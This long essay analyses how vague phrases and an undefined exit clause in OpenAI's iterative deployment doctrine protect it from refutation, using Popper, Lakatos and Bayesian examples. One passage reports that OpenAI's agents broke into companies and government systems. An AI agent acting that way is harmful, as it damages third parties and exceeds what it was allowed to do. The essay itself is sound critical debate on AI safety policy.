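# Vague terms and auxiliary assumptions that protect OpenAI's iterative deployment doctrine from refutation

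## What OpenAI's doctrine says and what it leaves open

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems in steps, so that developers can learn from each step's failures before taking the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats it as a safety strategy. The main alternative is to develop a powerful system in private and release it only once it is finished, to a public that has never used anything like it. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman described the strategy as releasing early versions of the technology so that people can get a feel for it and society can develop alongside it. He wrote that the idea was controversial at first but has since "become the industry standard".

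In rough outline, OpenAI trains a model, tests it and releases it to some or all of its users, who find uses and faults that nobody inside the company had thought of. The company then repairs what it can, turns the faults into new tests, and carries the repairs and the tests over to the next model. Altman told Lex Fridman in March 2023, the week GPT-4 came out, that the outside world "helps us discover things we cannot imagine", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. The first deployment can be small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credits the strategy with catching failures during limited use inside the company.

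Altman still held to the doctrine in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into several companies and government systems. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the New York Times, he called the break-ins part of a learning process and said confronting reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe.

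### The wording

OpenAI's published case for iterative deployment ("the doctrine") rests mainly on three texts. One of them, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI believed that the best way to handle the difficulties of deployment was "with a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

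Two years later, in March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* supported this with the premise that AI progress is continuous. If it is, the way to make the next system safe "is to learn from the current system", and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had previously expected AI to go from toy problems to world-changing power in one jump. On that view, developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI also said it was not certain that everything it believed was correct.

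In the third text, *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He expected OpenAI to get things wrong, but wrote that "we will learn quickly and course-correct". He added that iterative deployment was not meant to be the company's only safety strategy, because OpenAI also has to make the systems themselves safe.

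People often summarize the doctrine as four ideas: society adapts, feedback loops are tight, mistakes come while stakes are low, and iteration is careful. OpenAI used the phrases "tight feedback loop" and "careful iteration" in 2023, but the other two ideas are paraphrases of weaker or narrower claims.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions "time to understand what's happening", to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place. In 2025 it wrote that the aim was to "give society time to adapt to changes". Both sentences concern only the time available for adaptation, so they would remain true even if nobody adapted. OpenAI came closest to asserting that society does adapt in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), where it wrote that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology", but it went on to consider a superintelligence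 that society could not easily absorb in the "normal way".

The 2023 text uses the phrase "while the stakes are relatively low" in a sentence about people working out together what they want from AI. Altman linked low stakes to mistakes a few weeks later in the Fridman interview, without the word "relatively": "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low." He used the word again in April 2025, when he told the TED conference that OpenAI learns by "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", as The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* records. He did not say what the stakes were low relative to.

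### The advice and the claim under it

The doctrine contains an empirical claim and a recommendation to deploy in steps, and the two need different treatment. A company can follow the recommendation, follow it badly or ignore it, but the recommendation itself, like "see a dentist twice a year", is neither true nor false.

Deploying in steps is good advice only if three empirical assumptions hold: failures surface early, while the systems are still fairly weak; somebody then corrects them; and the harm in the meantime is bearable. Any of these could be false. A flaw might stay hidden until it appears in a much stronger model, or everyone might know about it and nobody fix it. A repair might come within a day and still be too late, because the damage was permanent.

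OpenAI rarely separates the advice from the factual claim. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the best way to make an AI system safe" is to release it gradually. Whether this is best depends partly on how the results of different policies compare, which is a factual question, though a hard one. In any actual decision to release, it also depends on how much harm is worth accepting for how much benefit, which no measurement can settle. Altman openly made this kind of judgement in a Politico podcast in October 2026. Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports in Greek that he thinks the world should accept some bad things in exchange for the technology's benefits. He would reject a deal that ruled out every large cyberattack, misuse and scam, but he would not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. Two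 people could therefore agree on exactly how much damage a release had done and still disagree about whether it was acceptable.

Evidence can still count for or against the recommendation, but less directly. If failures kept surfacing late, the safety argument for deploying in steps would be much weaker, but someone might still recommend it because they value wide access to the technology or think every alternative is worse. Conversely, even if failures surfaced early, were fixed and did little damage, a slower schedule with longer private testing might have done better. A record of failures, repairs and damage provides much of the evidence needed to judge the claim, but judging the recommendation requires comparing it with another policy.

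The advice also leaves the pace of releases open, as the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out shortly after the 2023 text appeared. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he argued that OpenAI's reasoning, taken literally, supports releasing one system, waiting until society has fully adapted and researchers have learned everything they can from it, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. In Alexander's view, nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

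Alexander tried to reconstruct a case for the speed. A careful company might want to build up a lead now and use it later, when the models are dangerous enough that extra time to study them is very valuable. Or an early, frightening but survivable accident might get the world to take the problem seriously while there is still time. Alexander said he was guessing at OpenAI's thinking, and he doubted that either argument worked. But a defender could use either one to justify moving fast, and OpenAI did not spell them out in the 2023 text.

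### What the four phrases leave unstated

To test the empirical claim, people need to know what would make it false. That requires specifying who has to do what, how to measure it, how much is enough, and by what date. For each phrase, the table lists what OpenAI left out of the three texts.

| Phrase | Who | Which measure | Which threshold | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Society adapts" (paraphrase) | Which people, lawmakers or institutions have to adapt | Laws in force, jobs, losses to fraud, public understanding or something else | How much adaptation is enough | Before the next release, or eventually |
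| "Tight feedback loop" | Who has to notice a failure, and who has to fix it | Speed of repair, number of repairs or whether the fault returns | The longest delay that is still "tight" | Whether the clock starts at the failure, its discovery or its disclosure |
| "Low-stakes mistakes" (paraphrase) | Whose losses count: users, bystanders or everyone | Money, injuries, deaths or how reversible the harm is | The level at which stakes stop being low | The date or model at which the low-stakes period ends |
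| "Careful iteration" | Who judges the care: OpenAI or an outsider | Tests run, time spent or problems found | The result that would stop a release | How long before release the checks must finish |

These are statements of principle, which readers don't expect to be as specific as a test protocol. OpenAI also has a policy document, the Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In the March 2025 text, OpenAI referred readers to it for "clear deployment criteria". The framework partly fills the bottom row. It helps much less with the first two because adaptation and speed of repair are facts about institutions, and a capability level describes what a model can do.

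### The exit clause

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift, in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and speeding up an unsafe race.

It named no level for any of them, and it did not say who would decide that the balance had shifted or what the changed plans would be. No particular amount of harm therefore contradicts the clause, because OpenAI can always answer that the balance has not shifted yet. Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change "starts to be a real threat". He asked whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which that happens, and whether that point certainly still lies ahead. He wanted OpenAI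 to publish firmer triggers for changing its plans, so that it could not redefine them later.

OpenAI's Charter, an earlier statement of principles, contains a firmer commitment. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and to start helping it instead. The Charter gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Astral Codex Ten raises the obvious questions of who estimates the chance and who decides what counts as AGI, but the trigger at least specifies a probability and a time period.

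The later texts were more specific in some places but still vague in others. In March 2025 OpenAI allowed that a model's risks might "become unacceptable even relative to benefits", and this time it listed possible responses: testing in secure settings, restricting access to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI had developed in place of the AI itself. It still did not say what would make a risk unacceptable. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company now wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. The 2023 clause specified no measure, but OpenAI now prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

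### What changed between the draft and the published text

An unusual record shows how some of the 2023 wording came about. Before publishing, Altman shared a draft with Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (Soares, 2023) shows passages of the draft alongside Soares's remarks and the final version, with some draft passages redacted at Altman's request. Overall, Soares thought Altman had deleted text and rephrased sentences "so as to admit more models" of the future, sometimes including Soares's own, but hadn't changed his own views much on the important disagreements.

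In the draft, OpenAI wrote that it had to keep deploying weaker versions of the technology to "avoid" a scenario in which humanity has one shot to get it right. Soares replied that deploying weak systems does not help to avoid the one-shot problems he expected. In the published text, OpenAI changed "avoid" to "minimize" and "scenario" to "scenarios", which makes the sentence much harder to refute. A single one-shot scenario would show that OpenAI had failed to avoid them, but even after several, OpenAI could still say that there would have been more without iterative deployment.

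Soares also told Altman that he didn't quite understand the exit clause because it was too vague, and asked him to spell it out. The final version adds three words to the clause, "around continuous deployment", which narrow down which plans would change but don't alter the condition that would trigger the change. The draft had also explained "aligned" models as ones that reliably follow their users' intentions, but the published text uses the word without that explanation.

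Not every edit went this way. After Soares complained that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, OpenAI added a sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Nobody has said how to measure that ratio, but it is a quantity that could fall.

One can read all this as evasion. Soares told Altman that the passage about one-shot scenarios struck him as "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work" of advancing AI. Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI was a normal corporation putting out nice-sounding statements to defuse criticism, though he said he was trying to resist that conclusion. He also worried that even a sincere company could wait for a final proof of danger that never comes.

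The more generous reading is that OpenAI chose vague wording because it didn't know how AI would develop. It acknowledged this uncertainty in 2023, noting that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far". If an informed critic says the future may look quite different, and an author loosens a sentence to allow for that, the author has done roughly what reviewers ask for. Altman also has a reason to distrust limits set in advance, because he now considers the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry".

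Soares's comparison doesn't show which reading is right, because it contains the edits but not Altman's reasons for them, and other readers of the draft may have prompted some of the changes. The generous reading seems plausible for "minimize" but less so for the exit clause. Uncertainty is a good reason to make a threshold provisional, as the Charter's "typical" trigger was, or to give it a wide margin and a review date. It is a weaker reason to have no threshold, especially after a reader had asked for more detail.

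## How vague words and auxiliary assumptions protect a claim

The simplest way to test a claim is to derive a prediction from it and see whether the prediction comes true. Let H be the claim and O the observation that ought to follow from it. If H is true, O must occur. When O doesn't occur, H is false:

1. H → O
2. ¬O
3. Therefore ¬H

(The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".) The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this logic. No number of successful predictions can prove a general claim, but one failed prediction can refute it. Popper therefore counted a theory as scientific only if people can specify in advance an observation that would prove it wrong.

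The difficulty is that few interesting claims imply an observation by themselves. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, made this point in the early twentieth century, and Newton's mechanics is the standard illustration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, the laws of motion and gravitation alone don't tell anyone what the night sky will look like. An astronomer also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the planets, and has to trust the telescope. These further premises are auxiliary assumptions. With A₁ to Aₙ standing for them and ∧ for "and", the argument becomes:

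1. (H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O
2. ¬O
3. Therefore ¬(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ)

The conclusion is now only that at least one premise is false. It could be H or any of the others, and logic alone can't determine which.

Someone who wants to keep H can therefore either blame an auxiliary assumption for the failed prediction or reinterpret H or O so that the prediction didn't fail. Popper objected to people saving a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption" (one made up for that purpose alone) or by reinterpreting the theory until it escapes refutation. He called this immunizing a theory, a term he credited to the philosopher Hans Albert. In a passage that Ondráček (2021) quotes in university lecture slides, Popper warned that if we allow it, "then every theory becomes unfalsifiable". He concluded that scientists must exclude "at least some immunizations". He was right to write "some",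 because astronomers discovered Neptune by assuming that an unseen planet explained why Uranus's orbit didn't match Newtonian predictions.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Either the laws were wrong or one of the auxiliary assumptions was. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently blamed the assumption that astronomers already knew every large body pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

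Le Verrier changed an auxiliary assumption to save Newton's theory, and the change had a consequence beyond the anomaly it was meant to explain. It implied that there was a planet in a particular patch of sky, where nobody had any other reason to expect one. This distinguishes it from the changes Popper condemned, which it otherwise resembles.

He later tried the same thing with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws allow, given the known planets. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more undiscovered bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing a planet cross the face of the Sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan. They searched for it for decades, including during total eclipses, but never confirmed its existence. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts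 for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

Before anyone had looked, these two proposals were equally respectable. The same man had made the same kind of change for the same reason, and nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which one would succeed. In both cases observers knew where to look and what they ought to find, so their observations could refute the Vulcan proposal.

Its failure didn't persuade astronomers to give up Newton's theory. They lived with the Mercury anomaly for decades, until Einstein offered a better one. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics in 1960, thought they had been right to keep Newton's theory, even though it turned out to be wrong.

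### Lakatos's test of progress

Lakatos concluded that Popper's rules were too strict, since good scientists routinely keep theories that count as refuted under them. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its hard core is the set of claims that its adherents decide not to give up, such as Newton's laws. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and adherents adjust these assumptions when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their role as paradoxical, because the core has no observable consequences without them but can survive almost any observation with them.

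Every research programme revises its auxiliary assumptions, so Lakatos judged programmes by what the revisions achieve. He called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only accommodate known facts or the new predictions keep failing.

Lakatos used "ad hoc" for three different faults in a revision. Some revisions predict nothing new. Others make new predictions that observers never confirm, as with the proposed planet Vulcan. A revision can also make successful predictions and still be an arbitrary patch, because it has nothing to do with the programme's own approach to solving problems. When a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, the Newtonian approach was to look for another body pulling on it, and the proposal of Neptune fitted that approach.

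Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. He said Marxists had made bold predictions, such as that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure, but Lakatos said their auxiliary hypotheses "were all cooked up after the event".

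Lakatos at first counted a predicted fact as new only if nobody already knew it and no rival programme predicted it. By that definition, Einstein got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, which also counts a known fact if the programme's core was not devised to explain it. Companies and governments often rewrite their rules after an accident and then point out that the new rules would have caught it. Neither definition gives them credit for this, because the rules were written to fit a known fact, but they do earn credit when the new rules catch something else.

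### What vagueness does to evidence

So far O has been something that either must happen or can't. Claims about safety are rarely like that. Even a very good safety policy will allow some accidents, so an accident can only make the claim less probable. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. If E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | ¬H) × P(¬H)]

P(H) is how confident someone is in the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is how confident they should be afterward. The other quantities are the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

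Suppose that someone is 70% confident that a company's way of releasing AI systems is safe, and then a serious incident occurs. If the claim is vague, it's hard to say what it rules out. Perhaps such an incident has a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false. Then

P(H | E) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.3) = 0.35 / 0.515 ≈ 0.68

The incident has barely changed anything. Now suppose the claim is sharp: it specifies a type of incident and a period, and such an incident has a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Then

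P(H | E) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

The person started with the same confidence and saw the same incident, but now has to think that this version of the claim is probably false. It would take nineteen separate incidents to lower confidence in the vague version as much, even if each one counted as fresh evidence. An honest person can update on every incident exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and still lose little confidence in the vague version, because it predicted so little.

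Vagueness also hurts people whose claim is true. If the period passes without an incident, confidence in the vague claim rises only from 0.70 to 0.72, while confidence in the sharp one rises to 0.84. A company that believes in its safety record therefore has a reason to state its claim sharply.

These figures are invented, and sharpening a real claim is harder because someone has to justify the 0.1. A company can't make incidents unlikely by declaring that they are. The sharp claim can also be false when the vague one is true, so a careful person might well start out less than 70% confident in it.

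### How blame spreads

Blaming an auxiliary assumption protects a claim differently, and we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much. Let H be the claim that releasing AI systems in steps brings dangerous flaws to light early, and let A be the auxiliary assumption that the company carried out the steps properly. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. Then a dangerous flaw comes to light late. Assume the probability of this is 0 if H and A are both true, and 0.5 in every other case.

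The table shows how probable each combination is before and after the bad result. Its last two columns give these probabilities for someone who was already 95% sure of A.

| | Before, with A at 0.6 | After | Before, with A at 0.95 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A both true | 0.42 | 0 | 0.665 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| H false, A true | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.285 | 0.85 |
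| Both false | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

With A at 0.6, the probability of H falls from 0.7 to 0.48, and that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.31. The claim is damaged, but it's still close to even odds, and the likeliest explanation is that the idea was sound and the company botched the execution. If independent tests had put A at 0.95, the same result would have brought H down to 0.10, while A would have slipped only to 0.85. With H's starting probability written as h and A's as a, the general formula is

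P(H | E) = h(1 − a) / (1 − ha)

The 0.5 cancels out. For a given starting confidence in H, what matters is how sure people were of the auxiliary.

The problem is worse for real claims because they depend on several auxiliaries. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true, so together they protect H about as well as the single shaky assumption did. After the bad result, the probability of H is 0.49, and the probability of each assumption has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.83. None of the five looks especially likely to be false, so a defender can plausibly blame a different one each time.

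Checking the assumptions around a doctrine's central claim often tests that claim better than concentrating on the claim alone. If outsiders have already confirmed that the company followed its procedures, that its monitoring worked and that users could report faults, the doctrine itself becomes the most likely explanation for a bad outcome.

Some auxiliary assumptions are also easier for a company to blame than others. Defending its doctrine by admitting that it was careless hurts its reputation much more than blaming attackers, customers or a faulty test, so assumptions about those three most need checking beforehand.

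Scholars disagree about how strictly to take "independent". The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argued that people may use an auxiliary only if they can justify it without relying on the observation they are trying to explain. He was writing about the argument that living things must have had a designer. Its advocates can invent whatever intentions they need the designer to have had. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, rejected Sober's requirement as too restrictive and argued that people may infer an auxiliary from the observations themselves, provided that it makes sense of many of them together and isn't tailored to each one separately. The case of Neptune supports Boudry, since Le Verrier's evidence for the planet was the anomaly he wanted to explain. But Neptune became a convincing explanation only after Galle found it. Until someone makes that kind of check, a diagnosis based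 entirely on the failure it explains is a conjecture and shouldn't get a probability of 0.95.

### Four ways a term absorbs evidence

Defenders who blame an auxiliary assumption must admit that the prediction failed, but a vague claim lets them avoid admitting even that. A vague term can protect a claim from contrary evidence in four ways: it specifies no quantity, its reference point shifts, people reclassify the event, or it sets no deadline.

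When a term has no quantity attached, like "tight" and "careful" in OpenAI's texts, nobody has fixed what O is. Boudry describes how horoscopes exploit this. Astrologers write predictions that have a specific reading and several loose ones. Readers remember the specific reading when it happens to fit, and otherwise fall back on a loose one. Naming a quantity doesn't help if nobody can measure it until the result is known. Sigmund Freud, for example, held that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as neurotics, and that a "quantitative factor" decides who falls ill. He conceded that he could only work out its size afterwards, from the illness.

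A claim has a moving reference point when people change what they compare a measurement with, even if the measurement itself is good. A billion dollars in losses is high compared with a million, but low compared with a catastrophe. Words such as "safer" and "relatively" make this easy when the writer doesn't say what the comparison is with. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared a closely related habit to a medieval castle, where people live on pleasant open land, the bailey, and retreat to an ugly stone tower, the motte, when someone attacks. In the same way, a person may ordinarily argue that a policy makes AI safe, retreat under criticism to the claim that it is safer than doing something reckless, and return to the stronger claim once the critic has left.

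Reclassification happens when defenders and critics agree on what would count as a failure, but the defenders deny that a particular event was one. After Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted that Christ would return in 1873–74, they argued that he had returned as an invisible spirit. A water diviner told the magician James Randi that he left his failures out of his score because his powers weren't working at those times and he was "just guessing".

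Defenders of iterative deployment can reclassify a failure as a lesson. Altman did this when he called the break-ins by OpenAI's agents part of a learning process. He may be right. The doctrine is supposed to work by exposing failures, so a failure isn't automatically evidence against it, just as a fire drill that reveals a blocked exit isn't evidence against fire drills. Reclassifying failures protects the doctrine from all evidence only if its defenders would call every failure a lesson, however large or late.

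A prediction with no date can't fail, because there is never a point by which it must have come true. Admirers of Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century astrologer, can always treat his unfulfilled prophecies as still to come. OpenAI's exit clause, under which it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, also has no date.

Boudry's examples come from a chapter based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman. They distinguish an immunizing strategy, which is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief, from an epistemic defence mechanism, which protects the belief but is part of its own structure. Omitting a quantity or date is normally a defence mechanism, since the omission is there from the day of publication. Reclassifying an event is more often an immunizing strategy, since defenders do it afterwards. Boudry admits that the line is often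 hard to draw.

The comparison between a company's safety policy and astrology concerns only how the claims are built. Boudry finds immunizing strategies "to a certain extent" in genuine science too. One vague term or convenient excuse is weak evidence of a problem. He treats systematic reliance on these strategies as the warning sign.

Well-informed people making serious forecasts do much the same. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When their forecasts failed, the experts often explained that:

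- the conditions they had assumed did not hold
- an unforeseeable shock had intervened
- the predicted outcome had almost happened
- they were right about the event but wrong about the timing
- politics is too unpredictable for the failure to mean much
- they had erred in the safer direction
- improbable things sometimes happen

Some experts predicted in the late 1980s that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power. After the party lost power, they could point out that hardliners had nearly seized control in the coup attempt of August 1991.

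The excuse about timing works only if the forecast left the date open. Experts who cited a near miss, or who claimed to have erred in the safer direction, were judging their forecasts by what might have happened instead of what did. The first two excuses on the list blame auxiliary assumptions. Any of these excuses can be true, and the coup might really have come close to succeeding. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them so unevenly. Those whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. He had also asked some experts beforehand how probable the various outcomes were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right, so he could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each result should change their beliefs. Those whose forecasts failed changed their beliefs less than their own estimates implied they should.

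### When holding on is right

A claim can be true even after its defenders have made many excuses for it, so dropping it at that point can be a mistake. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, and for nearly three centuries nobody could detect the shift. His followers could answer that the stars were too far away for existing instruments, without saying when the shift should become detectable. That answer was correct, and astronomers finally measured the shift in 1838, long after they had accepted that the Earth moves.

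Lakatos therefore gave programmes a lot of time. He wrote that all theories "are born refuted and die refuted", and insisted that even a degenerating programme might recover. OpenAI's defenders can reasonably ask for some of the same patience. The doctrine is largely about systems more powerful than today's, so much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. An early run of bad incidents might turn out to be an anomaly like Mercury's orbit or the missing stellar shift, rather than a reason to abandon the doctrine.

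The philosopher Paul Feyerabend saw a problem with this patience. If scientists must abandon every degenerating programme, they will abandon some that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Popper of encouraging. But calling a programme degenerating has no consequences if they may keep working on it anyway. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards would have practical force only with a time limit. Lakatos set none, so anyone who has waited ten years for a recovery can always ask why they shouldn't wait another.

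Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. Scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no fuller answer in his surviving letters and treats the problem as open. His followers' record suggests that appraisal is risky too. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the environmental programme for explaining group differences in IQ was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

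Feyerabend's objection is strongest against rules about what to believe. A scientist who clings to a failing theory mostly wastes time and money, and the long wait for the stellar shift put no bystanders at risk. A company that releases AI systems has to decide on particular days whether to go ahead, and other people suffer part of the harm if it's wrong. It can set a deadline without pretending that the date follows from logic, just as doctors fix the length of a drug trial in advance. Missing the deadline would oblige the company to stop or explain publicly why it was carrying on, but it wouldn't prove the doctrine false.

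Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a struggling programme, but he did require its supporters to be honest about its failures. That is hard when a claim has no quantity, fixed comparison or date, because they have no definite way to recognize a failure.

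## Who adapts when "society adapts", and by when

OpenAI's claim about adaptation has no quantity and no date, and it is also unclear what kind of change would count. "Society adapts" can mean at least four things:

- People become familiar with AI. They have used a chatbot and know roughly what it does well and where it goes wrong.
- Firms and workers adjust. Companies reorganize their work, and people retrain or change jobs.
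- Institutions make rules, such as safety duties for developers or deadlines for reporting incidents.
- Defences against a named harm are in place, such as repaired software or protection against a new disease.

A hospital could do well on the first three and still fail the fourth. Its nurses might consult a chatbot every day, its billing department might have reorganized around one, and a new law might require it to report cyberattacks. None of this would stop an attacker from exploiting a software flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed.

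In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI, experience its benefits and downsides, adapt the economy and regulate. That list covers the first three meanings but leaves out defences, which OpenAI included in later texts. In November 2025 it called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" and suggested using AI to detect and prevent bioterrorism. In April 2026 Altman wrote that society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and that people should quickly use AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He called this an expansion of iterative deployment.

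OpenAI is entitled to expand its strategy, but evidence for the easier part, people getting used to AI, can now be mistaken for evidence for the harder part, building defences against its misuse. In its November 2025 text, OpenAI remarked that daily life had carried on after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. It added that society finds ways to co-evolve with AI. A reader could easily take the first remark as support for the second, but it is very weak evidence about defences, because people would have got used to chatbots whether or not hospitals could withstand an AI-assisted attack.

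OpenAI gave a better example in the same text. After the internet emerged, people built the field of cybersecurity, with encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, and brought the risk down to a level society could tolerate. Several organizations measure how well that field is doing every year.

The lack of a deadline for adapting matters just as much. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies added seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests. The US government began requiring seatbelts in new cars in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Throughout those years, someone could truthfully have said that society was still adapting.

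### Adaptation as less harm from the same technology

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a usable definition of adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely the capability has spread and who can use it.

They describe harm as the end of a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. AI companies act on the first two links when they train a model to refuse requests or restrict who can use it. Adaptation acts on the last three. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access to its computers. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails, so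 fewer attempts succeed (defence). It can also limit the damage after a break-in, for example by planting false documents among the real ones (remedy).

The definition is easy to put into symbols. Let L(c, d, a) be the expected loss when AI has capability c and diffusion d, and society has protections a. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the change in losses splits into two parts:

L(c₁, d₁, a₁) − L(c₀, d₀, a₀) = [L(c₁, d₁, a₀) − L(c₀, d₀, a₀)] + [L(c₁, d₁, a₁) − L(c₁, d₁, a₀)]

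The first bracket is how much worse things would have become with the new AI and the old protections. The second is the effect of adaptation. Suppose yearly fraud losses rise from $100 million to $150 million, but would have reached $240 million without new protections. Adaptation saved $90 million, even though losses rose by $50 million.

So neither a rise nor a fall in harm shows whether society is adapting. Growing use of AI doesn't show that it is either, because more use increases d and is part of what society has to adapt to. Familiarity with AI counts as adaptation only as far as it lowers harm, as when someone who knows that AI can imitate voices hangs up on a scammer imitating her son.

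Nobody can observe L(c₁, d₁, a₀), the loss that would have occurred without the new protections, so researchers have to estimate it. It's often easier to check whether the protections exist and work. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, implements it, and measures its effect. They also advise companies to release models in stages to give society more time, which supports part of OpenAI's case. But they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could be permanent. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the danger.

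### The case that institutions have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why they think there is time to build that resilience.

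*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Before a new model affects society, developers have to turn it into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organizations and laws have to change. Each stage can go only so fast, and a better model doesn't remove most of these limits because they lie outside the technology. Hardly anyone was using "thinking" models nearly a year after companies first released them. On this view, institutions have many chances to step in, even if AI improves very quickly. In slides with the same title, Narayanan wrote of preparedness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

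They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The example shows the weak point in their argument, because slow institutions delay harm only when the harm depends on those institutions adopting the technology. A bank may need years of legal and technical work before it lets an AI approve loans, but a criminal who uses AI to attack the bank needs nobody's permission, while any repairs have to go through the bank's own procedures.

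Narayanan and Kapoor use slow adoption mainly to support their economic conclusions. Their safety argument is primarily that people can keep AI systems under control without first aligning them. Someone can therefore accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still doubt that society is ready for its dangers.

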